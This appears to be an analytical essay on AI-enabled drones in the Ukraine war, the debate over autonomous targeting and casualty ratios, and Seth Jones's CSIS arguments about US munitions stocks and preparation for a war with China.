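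An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 meters around valuable equipment. The link therefore tends to break in the last moments of the attack, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

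Onboard software removes the need for that link. In one system Bondar saw demonstrated, the pilot flips a switch when a truck appears on the screen. One algorithm then follows the truck in the camera image while another steers the drone toward it. If the drone locks on before it enters the jammed area, it can continue toward the truck despite the noise.

Jammers can also block satellite positioning, so some of Ukraine's long-range drones navigate on the way to the target by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images and terrain data. AI isn't the only defense against jamming. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn note in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (2026) that Ukraine also steers attack drones through fiber-optic cables, which radio noise can't affect. But a cable has to stretch all the way to the target, so one seems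 unlikely to replace the Hornet's software at 150 kilometers.

Automatic guidance may make drones much more likely to hit their targets. Bondar's interviewees put the success rate at 70 to 80 percent with it, compared with 10 to 20 percent without it. Highly skilled pilots already manage 30 to 50 percent by hand, so they gain less. These estimates predate the Hornet's campaign and come from soldiers and from companies, some of which sell the technology. Success also includes a hit within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

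### Who chooses the target

The term "autonomous drone" can mean several things. Under remote control, a pilot steers the drone until impact. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all of the machines remotely.

With automatic guidance in the last phase of flight, a person picks the target and the software completes the attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone that can fly its last 500 meters unaided. The pilot selected an old car moving along a dirt road, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car.

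A weapon that chooses its own targets is a much bigger step. The Pentagon uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

Jones and McCabe call the Hornet "autonomous" and write that it identifies "legitimate Russian targets", but they don't say whether a person confirms the target before it strikes. Their description would fit a drone that only guides itself to a target or one that also chooses the target. RSIS says such drones home in "semi-autonomously", while Cory Alpert writes in a Straits Times opinion piece, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), that Hornets attack supply routes around Mariupol without human intervention. Some of the confusion may come from Ukraine. Bondar found that the country had no legal definition of autonomy and that Ukrainian sources often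 used "autonomous" for any unmanned system.

Software can learn to recognize a van, but whether the van is a "legitimate" target under the law depends on who is using it and for what. One Ukrainian recognition system in Bondar's study can identify civilian cars and minivans among its target types. An image in Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) shows a Hornet about to hit what the caption calls a Russian van. The van may well have been carrying soldiers or ammunition, but its shape alone could not establish that.

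Jones and McCabe give no error rates for the Hornet. The useful figures would be how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, and how often a person catches the mistake. A success rate would not be enough, because a drone that destroys the wrong van has still hit what it aimed at. Bondar reports a comparable error rate for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles, and says 1.6 percent of its alarms are false.

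In March 2025 Bondar concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield and that people still made the decision to attack. Operators could override the software, but not in every case. By her description of VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, the pilot can adjust the drone's path after lock-on only while the radio link survives. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on and nobody can call it back.

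Later reports make her conclusion less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a drone developer's claim that Ukraine tested ten autonomous drones near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. According to the developer, the drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without a human deciding to strike. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim. According to the article, Ukraine officially fields no weapons that choose their own targets and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the Hornet or with the guidance systems that Bondar and NPR describe.

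Ukraine has given its weapons more autonomy against uncrewed targets. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to deaths. Exhausted analysts may approve AI recommendations they have no time to check, according to the same article.

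Bondar's recent work is on Russia. In *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* (2026), an episode of The AI Policy Podcast, she discusses reports that include the claim that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system. If it has, her 2025 conclusion no longer holds for the war as a whole.

### What raised the casualty ratio?

For much of the war, Russia suffered two to three casualties for each Ukrainian one. Jones and McCabe estimate that the ratio probably rose to nearly 8:1 in the first half of 2026, largely because Ukraine used drones, including AI-enabled ones, in the interdiction campaign.

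The ratio matches the growth in CSIS's cumulative estimates between December 2025 and June 2026, when the Russian estimate rose by about 200,000 casualties and both ends of the Ukrainian range rose by 25,000. But the Ukrainian range is 100,000 wide, so a small revision would change the ratio a great deal. If Ukraine suffered 75,000 casualties in those six months, the ratio was about 2.7:1 and did not jump.

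If the jump in the casualty ratio was real, it must have come mostly from lower Ukrainian casualties, because Russia's monthly casualties were no higher than before. The cumulative estimates imply roughly 36,000 Russian casualties a month between May and December 2025, though CSIS began including the missing during that period. At 32,000 Russian casualties a month, a ratio of 2:1 or 3:1 implies about 11,000 to 16,000 Ukrainian casualties, and a ratio of 8:1 implies 4,000. An explanation has to account for that fall, which is more surprising because Ukraine was counterattacking at the time.

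Interdiction could have contributed by keeping shells and drones from Russian units. Ukraine's tactics in the kill zone could also have helped. This is the strip along the front, about 20 to 40 kilometers wide according to Jones and McCabe, where drones make almost any movement deadly. Russian commanders send in as many as half a dozen soldiers at a time, while Ukraine generally keeps foot soldiers out. Ukraine also uses ground robots for some dangerous work. AP cites President Volodymyr Zelensky's statement that they supported more than 20,000 missions over three months in 2026, including supply runs and medical evacuations. Such robots can keep Ukrainian drivers out of danger even if they can't recognize targets.

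Drones clearly cause most of the casualties. Jones and McCabe cite estimates that they account for 90 percent or more of Russian casualties, while the Council on Foreign Relations puts their share of casualties in the kill zone lower, at 75 to 85 percent. Neither figure measures how many of those drones used AI. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. That share has presumably grown since, but a person may still have steered many of the drones that caused these casualties.

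Direct hits by mid-range drones can explain only a small share of Russian casualties. If each of the 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May had killed or wounded ten Russians, the total would have been 1,300, or about 4 percent of a month's casualties. Analysts surely missed some strikes, but most of the drones' effect would still have to come indirectly, through lost supplies and disrupted movement.

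Jones and McCabe name other reasons for Russia's heavy casualties, including its strategy of attrition, poorly trained infantry, low morale, corruption and Ukraine's layered defenses. Most of these were already present when the casualty ratio was 2:1 or 3:1, so they explain the high losses better than a sudden change in the ratio. Russia's loss of Starlink access fits the timing, since SpaceX restricted it in early 2026. Jones and McCabe think the restriction probably worsened Russian command problems and helped Ukraine counterattack. The Council on Foreign Relations article credits drones for much of Ukraine's recent success, including the recapture of 78 square miles in five days that February. But mid-range strikes increased in the same months as the Starlink restrictions, so the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

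Bronk offers another explanation for the success of the mid-range strikes. Ukraine's long-range attacks forced Russia to spread its air defenses across more of the country, which left fewer near the front. Many more drones then got through to the supply routes, especially around Crimea. Some would have gotten through even without better software.

The strike data don't isolate the effect of AI. Sorting 20,000 incidents by target and distance can show where Ukraine attacked, but not what piloted drones would have achieved in the same places. To estimate AI's effect, Jones and McCabe would need to compare Hornets with similar drones that lack the recognition software, under similar jamming and air defenses. Better guidance very likely made the strikes more effective, but how much it contributed to the casualty ratio is unknown.

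### Defense, swarms and airpower

Jones argues that the drone campaign has not changed the basic balance of the ground war, which still "heavily favors the defender". Drones can wreck a supply route, but soldiers still have to cross the kill zone to take ground. Even with the drone strikes, Ukraine's counterattacks in 2026 moved about as slowly as Russia's offensives.

His CSIS colleague Benjamin Jensen is more optimistic about offense. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) agrees that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to concentrate forces, but argues that drone swarms can make offense viable again if commanders pair them with a clear operational concept. He explores how US forces might use swarms in the Baltics, Kaliningrad and the South China Sea. The drones in a true swarm communicate, make decisions and adapt to one another, which could let an attacker concentrate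 firepower without first gathering thousands of soldiers in one place.

Bondar found only small-scale experiments with swarms in early 2025. By September 2026, Fink and Westlake (2026) were reporting in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already used swarm systems. Jensen's argument therefore concerns a weapon already in use, but its use doesn't show that swarms can achieve a breakthrough. In the earlier attack near Lyptsi, the machines destroyed Russian positions, and the surviving robots then went back behind Ukrainian lines. Holding the ground would have required troops or machines to stay there under attack from Russian drones. Defenders can use swarms as well, so Jensen's claim depends on attackers gaining more from them.

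Airpower specialists are less inclined to see a new kind of war. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls drones "airpower in another form" and a substitute for the larger, better-equipped air force that Ukraine lacks. Its publisher, the Air & Space Forces Association, exists to support the US Air Force and Space Force and so has an interest in that view, but Jones expresses a similar one when he refers to "classic air interdiction."

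The editorial defines air superiority as the freedom to attack while limiting the enemy's freedom to do the same. Drones have done much more to help Ukraine attack than to limit Russian attacks. Ukraine can now hit trucks, depots and refineries far behind the front, though Bronk notes that small drones can't destroy larger, hardened targets. Meanwhile, Russian Su-34 bombers release hundreds of heavy glide bombs a week at Ukrainian positions and nearby cities. They release them from about 70 kilometers behind Russian lines, where the missiles on Ukraine's F-16s can't effectively reach the bombers.

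## What Jones concludes for military planning

Jones thinks the outcome of a long war depends largely on which side can replace its lost soldiers and weapons. He applied this idea to the United States in CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* in January 2023, warning that in a war with China over Taiwan, the country would probably run out of some munitions in less than a week.

Aid to Ukraine had run down some American weapons stocks. By late August 2022, Jones writes, the United States had given Ukraine seven years' worth of Javelin anti-tank missiles at 2022 production rates. By January 2023 it had provided up to 1,074,000 heavy artillery shells. It had also begun sending smaller howitzers because the standard ones and their ammunition were running short.

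Jones acknowledges that few of these weapons would help defend Taiwan. Ukraine is fighting mainly on land with support from the air, while a war with China would probably take place at sea and in the air. But the evidence about American industry still applies. If factories could not quickly replace shells and Javelins, they would probably struggle with more complex missiles too.

### The estimates in "Empty Bins"

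Jones bases his figures for missile use on a war game that CSIS ran nearly two dozen times. US forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks: 4,000 JASSMs, which aircraft launch mainly at land targets; 450 LRASMs, a related anti-ship missile; 400 Harpoons; and 400 Tomahawks. In every run they used up their LRASMs within the first week, so 450 was their whole supply, and they might have fired more.

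Under the game's rules, strong Chinese air defenses keep most aircraft too far away to drop cheaper, short-range bombs. Every run uses this assumption, so repeating the game can't test it. Jones also cites a study from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research group, in which LRASM and JASSM stocks run out in about a week.

His replacement times measure three different things:

| Estimate | What it measures |
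|---|---|
| Javelin: 7 years | Missiles sent to Ukraine by August 2022, divided by yearly output at the 2022 rate |
| LRASM: nearly 2 years | The time it takes to produce the missile; a full order takes longer |
| Major US weapons: 8.4 years on average | The time to replace whole inventories, including ships and satellites, at surge production rates |

The Javelin figure would be lower if factories sped up production. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Inventories* estimates that replacing 5,200 guided artillery shells would take seven years at the recent production rate but four at the surge rate. The 8.4-year average is a poor guide to any single missile. For the LRASM, planned purchases are a more useful comparison. The 2023 budget proposed buying 88, so at that pace the United States would need about five years to buy what it fired in the first week of the war game.

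If an army runs out of missiles in a week and new ones take two years to produce, factories cannot replace them in a short war. Ukraine's allies can send weapons across its western border, but Taiwan is an island that China could blockade. Jones therefore wants larger stocks in the region before any fighting starts. Wartime production would matter only if the war lasted for years, which he thinks is likely in a war between major powers.

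Jones blames the slow pace of weapons production partly on how the Pentagon buys. It is the only American customer for these weapons, and it orders most munitions one year at a time, so companies hesitate to expand. Some parts also come from a single supplier. Williams International, for example, builds the engines for most American cruise missiles. Jones recommends multiyear contracts, more production with allies and a reserve of the parts that take longest to make.

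In 2026 the United States drew heavily on its missile stocks in a 39-day campaign against Iran, a weaker opponent. Cancian and Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, estimate that it fired over 1,100 JASSMs and more than 1,000 Tomahawks. That is about 26 Tomahawks a day, compared with 19 in the war game, so the game's figure was not extravagant. But US forces fired only about 28 JASSMs a day, compared with 190 in the game. According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, they used about a third of their JASSMs. That would leave roughly 2,200, or less than 12 days' supply at the war game's pace.

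The same article supports Jones's view that aid to Ukraine did not cause the wider shortage. The United States gave Ukraine 102 kinds of equipment, and used only four of them itself in the air war against Iran. The important exception is the Patriot interceptor, of which Ukraine received about 600. The article attributes the shortage more to decisions made after the Cold War, when the Pentagon planned for short regional wars and encouraged defense companies to merge, and the number of main contractors fell from 51 to 5.

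Jones also argues that low stocks weaken deterrence. This claim is harder to establish than the shortage. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression* notes that experts' early estimates of a war's length and casualties have often been off by 100 percent or more. An aggressor that attacked because American stocks were low would be taking an enormous gamble, though leaders sometimes take such gambles, as Russia's did in 2022.

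### What has changed in war

*War and the Modern Battlefield* (Jones and Daniels, 2025) collects fifteen chapters by CSIS scholars on the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. In the introduction, Eliot Cohen thinks war is changing too quickly to describe as steady evolution. Armies had used drones before, but Ukraine went from a few hundred drones to making millions a year, which changed how soldiers fight on the ground. Cohen also points to AI that finds targets and to the spread of satellites.

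Other aspects of war have stayed the same. Cohen writes that the United States and its allies have rediscovered the importance of industrial production. In 2022 American factories made only slightly more heavy artillery shells in a month than Ukraine fired in a day. Commanders still work under pressure and in confusion, and Cohen sees no guarantee that new technology will improve their decisions. Cynthia Cook, who wrote the chapter on logistics, finds that supply matters as much as ever and warns that the lessons of one war may apply only partly to another.

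Jones wrote the first chapter and the conclusion and co-wrote a chapter on irregular warfare. In the conclusion, he argues that war is still violence meant to impose one side's will on the other, although drones, AI and commercial satellites are changing how armies fight. He then asks how the United States should prepare for China.

His answer is an "offset", an affordable way to counter an enemy's advantages by combining technology with a plan for using it. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. From the 1970s it developed sensors and guided weapons to hit Soviet reinforcements behind the front. Jones now wants a plan to stop an invasion of Taiwan by quickly destroying the ships, helicopters and planes that carry Chinese troops. That plan determines what he would buy:

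| Weapon | Jones's advice | His reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap aerial drones | Buy large numbers, especially ones that need no runway | They are expendable and risk no crew |
| Long-range missiles | Buy many more, at a lower price | An LRASM costs over $3 million and a longer-range JASSM about $1.5 million |
| Attack submarines and underwater drones | Buy both | China has trouble finding submarines, but each one lost would cost $4.5 billion and endanger about 132 sailors |
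| Stealth bombers and fighters | Keep them central | Bombers can operate from bases beyond the range of Chinese ballistic missiles |
| Destroyers and aircraft carriers | Rely on them less | They are highly exposed |
| Heavy tanks | Rely on them less | They would be little help in this war |

Jones has less to say about stopping enemy drones. He wants hardened aircraft shelters, missile defenses at bases and more air defense systems, but he doesn't propose a separate program against drones. The shelters are clearly worth having. The United States lost a radar plane parked in the open at a Saudi base in March 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*. But shelters protect only what fits inside them, and missiles are an expensive way to shoot down cheap drones. An essay from AEI, a Washington think tank, describes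 how Ukraine saves its interceptors by sending mobile teams to shoot at long-range drones with rifles and shotguns.

Jones made several of these points more informally in May 2025 at *Conflict in Focus*, a CSIS event on the lessons of the war. He said Ukraine needed expendable drones, so it made no sense to risk an MQ-9, a large and expensive American model, near the front. In 2022 and 2023 he had recommended sending Ukraine the smaller, related MQ-1C. He also said it seems hard to take territory without both infantry and armor. When Navy captain Quinton Packard defended aircraft carriers, Jones replied that he wouldn't want to be on one "once the shooting starts in the Pacific".

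Jones's remarks about armor are hard to reconcile with the low priority he gives tanks. Tanks would matter little in the Taiwan Strait, but in the first chapter of the 2025 book he advises preparing for two wars at once instead of focusing on one region. If the second war were against Russia, the United States might need the tanks that his plan for Taiwan does without. He says that giving China priority does not rule out preparing for other enemies, but he doesn't explain how to divide the money.

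Jones is more consistent about commercial companies. In *The American Edge*, Jones (2025) argues that the US military should work more closely with innovative firms such as SpaceX, Microsoft and the military technology company Anduril. At the CSIS event, he said he was struck by how closely Ukrainian front-line units worked with companies as Russia changed its jamming. That contact may matter more than whether a product is commercial. In The Cipher Brief's *Ukraine is a Crucible of Innovation, Not a Perfect Blueprint*, a Ukrainian regimental commander complains that Western drones fail as soon as they meet Russian jamming and that most of their makers don't listen. Depending on a company is also risky, as both armies learned when SpaceX restricted Starlink.

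### What Russia learned

In *In the Shadow of Ukraine*, published in September 2023, Jones examined how Russian military thinkers saw war over the next five years. They expected that the United States would remain Russia's main enemy and that the way armies fight would change rapidly. Jones concluded that Russia would need to cooperate with China and others on long-range precision weapons, unmanned systems and AI to adapt. He also found Russian leaders committed to rebuilding the military, especially the army, though he expected them to find it difficult.

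The forecast about foreign help has held up best. In the 2025 book, Jones reports that Chinese companies helped design Russia's Garpiya attack drone and that China supplied machine tools, drone engines and microelectronics. Iran helped set up production of Shahed drones in Russia. North Korea sent shells, missiles and about 15,000 soldiers. The evidence on AI is thinner and rests partly on unconfirmed reports that Russia has fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

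Russia's ideas about airpower have changed less than its arsenal. CNA (2025), an American research organization, found that Russian theorists wanted a larger air force, stronger air defenses and better long-range weapons, but had not proposed fundamental changes in doctrine. Jones gives the United States nearly the opposite advice because he thinks new technology brings little advantage without a new plan for using it.

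Russia's attempt to rebuild its army has had mixed results. According to the US Army War College's *Innovation and Adaptation Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War 2024*, recruiting kept the army supplied with soldiers in a year when it lost more than 5,000 tanks and infantry vehicles. By mid-2026, however, CSIS estimated that Russia was losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) reports that Russia has reorganized its units at every level for a slow war of fixed positions, and that they probably can no longer carry out large-scale maneuvers effectively. Russia has adapted its army to the war in Ukraine but has not yet built the force it would want against its main enemy. That could still change, since Jones's five-year period runs until 2028.

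### Would a war with China be different?

Distance is the most obvious difference. Guam is 1,600 miles from Taiwan and Hawaii more than 5,000, far beyond the range of the small drones that dominate the front in Ukraine. Naval drones drove Russia's fleet from the western Black Sea, but Packard said that was a confined sea. He said they might also work in the Taiwan Strait but would achieve little in the middle of the Pacific.

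The armed forces would also be richer. The Cipher Brief article notes that the United States has kept its most advanced fighter aircraft out of Ukraine, so the war provides little evidence of how they would perform. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025), from another Washington research group, recommends that the Pentagon develop ways to "translate" Ukraine's lessons for the Pacific.

AEI accepts that the opening of a war between the United States and China would look different, but asks how long that phase would last. Stealth aircraft and advanced missiles are expensive and slow to replace, so once they ran out, both sides might have to fight with simpler weapons like those used in Ukraine. Jones estimates that the United States would run out of its best anti-ship missiles within days, which makes this more plausible.

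Simpler weapons would still have to reach the fighting. Taiwanese troops could launch short-range drones at an invasion fleet from their own coast, but American troops on Guam would be too far away. Ukraine's experience with cheap drones is therefore more useful to Taiwan than to most of the US forces that would come to its aid. Taiwan would need to stock the drones before a blockade began.

AEI's essay also gives a reason to be cautious about Jones's advice that the United States buy cheaper long-range missiles. It reports that Ukraine regularly shot down 90 to 100 percent of Russia's cruise missiles, and it warns that simpler American missiles might not get through Chinese defenses either, though stealthier models should do better. Lower prices would be worth little if the missiles were much easier to shoot down.

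Two articles from November 2026 argue that American forces are learning too slowly from Ukraine. Buzzard (2026), in *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, draws on more than 30 trips to Ukraine as head of the US and NATO commands that assist its military. He argues that to learn from a war rather than just watch it, an army has to change its equipment, training and organization, test the changes and repeat the process faster than its enemies.

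Andreasen (2026), in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, disputes the claim that American forces have little to learn because they would fight differently. The paper cites an exercise in Bavaria in April and May 2026, in which Ukrainian drone teams joined the opposing side against a US armored brigade. The brigade had standard jamming and counter-drone equipment, but the Ukrainians found its moving vehicles within minutes, helped by the dust the vehicles raised. Simulated strikes wiped out the brigade, and the organizers had to put vehicles back into play to continue the exercise. Andreasen credits the way the Ukrainians fought more than their drones. The crews shared what they saw through Ukraine's Delta system and communicated directly across units.

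Andreasen helped arrange the Ukrainians' participation and hoped an American defeat would push the Army to change. His account is still strong evidence against the idea that American maneuver alone would overcome drones, because the brigade was using current American methods. It is most relevant to a land war in Europe and much less relevant to planning for Taiwan.

Jones takes a position between the two camps. He calls claims that bombers and modern fighters are obsolete "largely meaningless" unless they relate to a plan against a specific enemy, but he writes that the United States "is not adequately prepared for the future of warfare". He differs from Buzzard mainly in starting with the enemy and the plan and then choosing the technology, while Buzzard puts more emphasis on continual adaptation.

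Jones's approach makes it easier to decide what to buy, but it depends on predicting the war correctly. If China blockaded Taiwan without trying to land, a plan to sink landing ships would not solve the problem, although submarines and long-range missiles would still be useful. At the 2025 event, retired general David Barno asked how much effort the US military puts into adapting quickly to fights it hasn't imagined.

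### What the United States has adopted

Munitions are the area where US policy has moved closest to Jones's advice. Shortly before "Empty Bins" appeared, Congress authorized multiyear contracts for several missiles, including the LRASM and JASSM. The Trump administration has since signed agreements with manufacturers to expand production. According to Cancian and Park, the goal is to raise annual production of Tomahawks from fewer than 200 to more than 1,000, and of the latest Patriot interceptor from about 650 to 2,000. The administration also requested 785 Tomahawks for 2027, after a decade in which purchases averaged 86 a year.

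Most of these missiles will take years to arrive. Cancian and Park expect the first of the 785 Tomahawks to arrive in March 2030 and the stockpile to return to its level before the Iran war late that year. They caution that factories may not produce as much as their new capacity allows. CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* concludes that three consecutive administrations have failed to deal adequately with the underlying problem.

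Progress on drones is harder to judge. In July 2025 the Pentagon issued a directive on "drone dominance", and Andreasen hoped the exercise in Bavaria would lead Army leaders to carry it out faster. He still hears senior leaders say that Americans would fight differently. The Army has also decided to redesign its tank. The new M1E3 will have a hybrid engine and enough electrical power to run jammers and support drones. These changes may make the tank more useful in Europe, but they won't help the Army get it to the Taiwan Strait.
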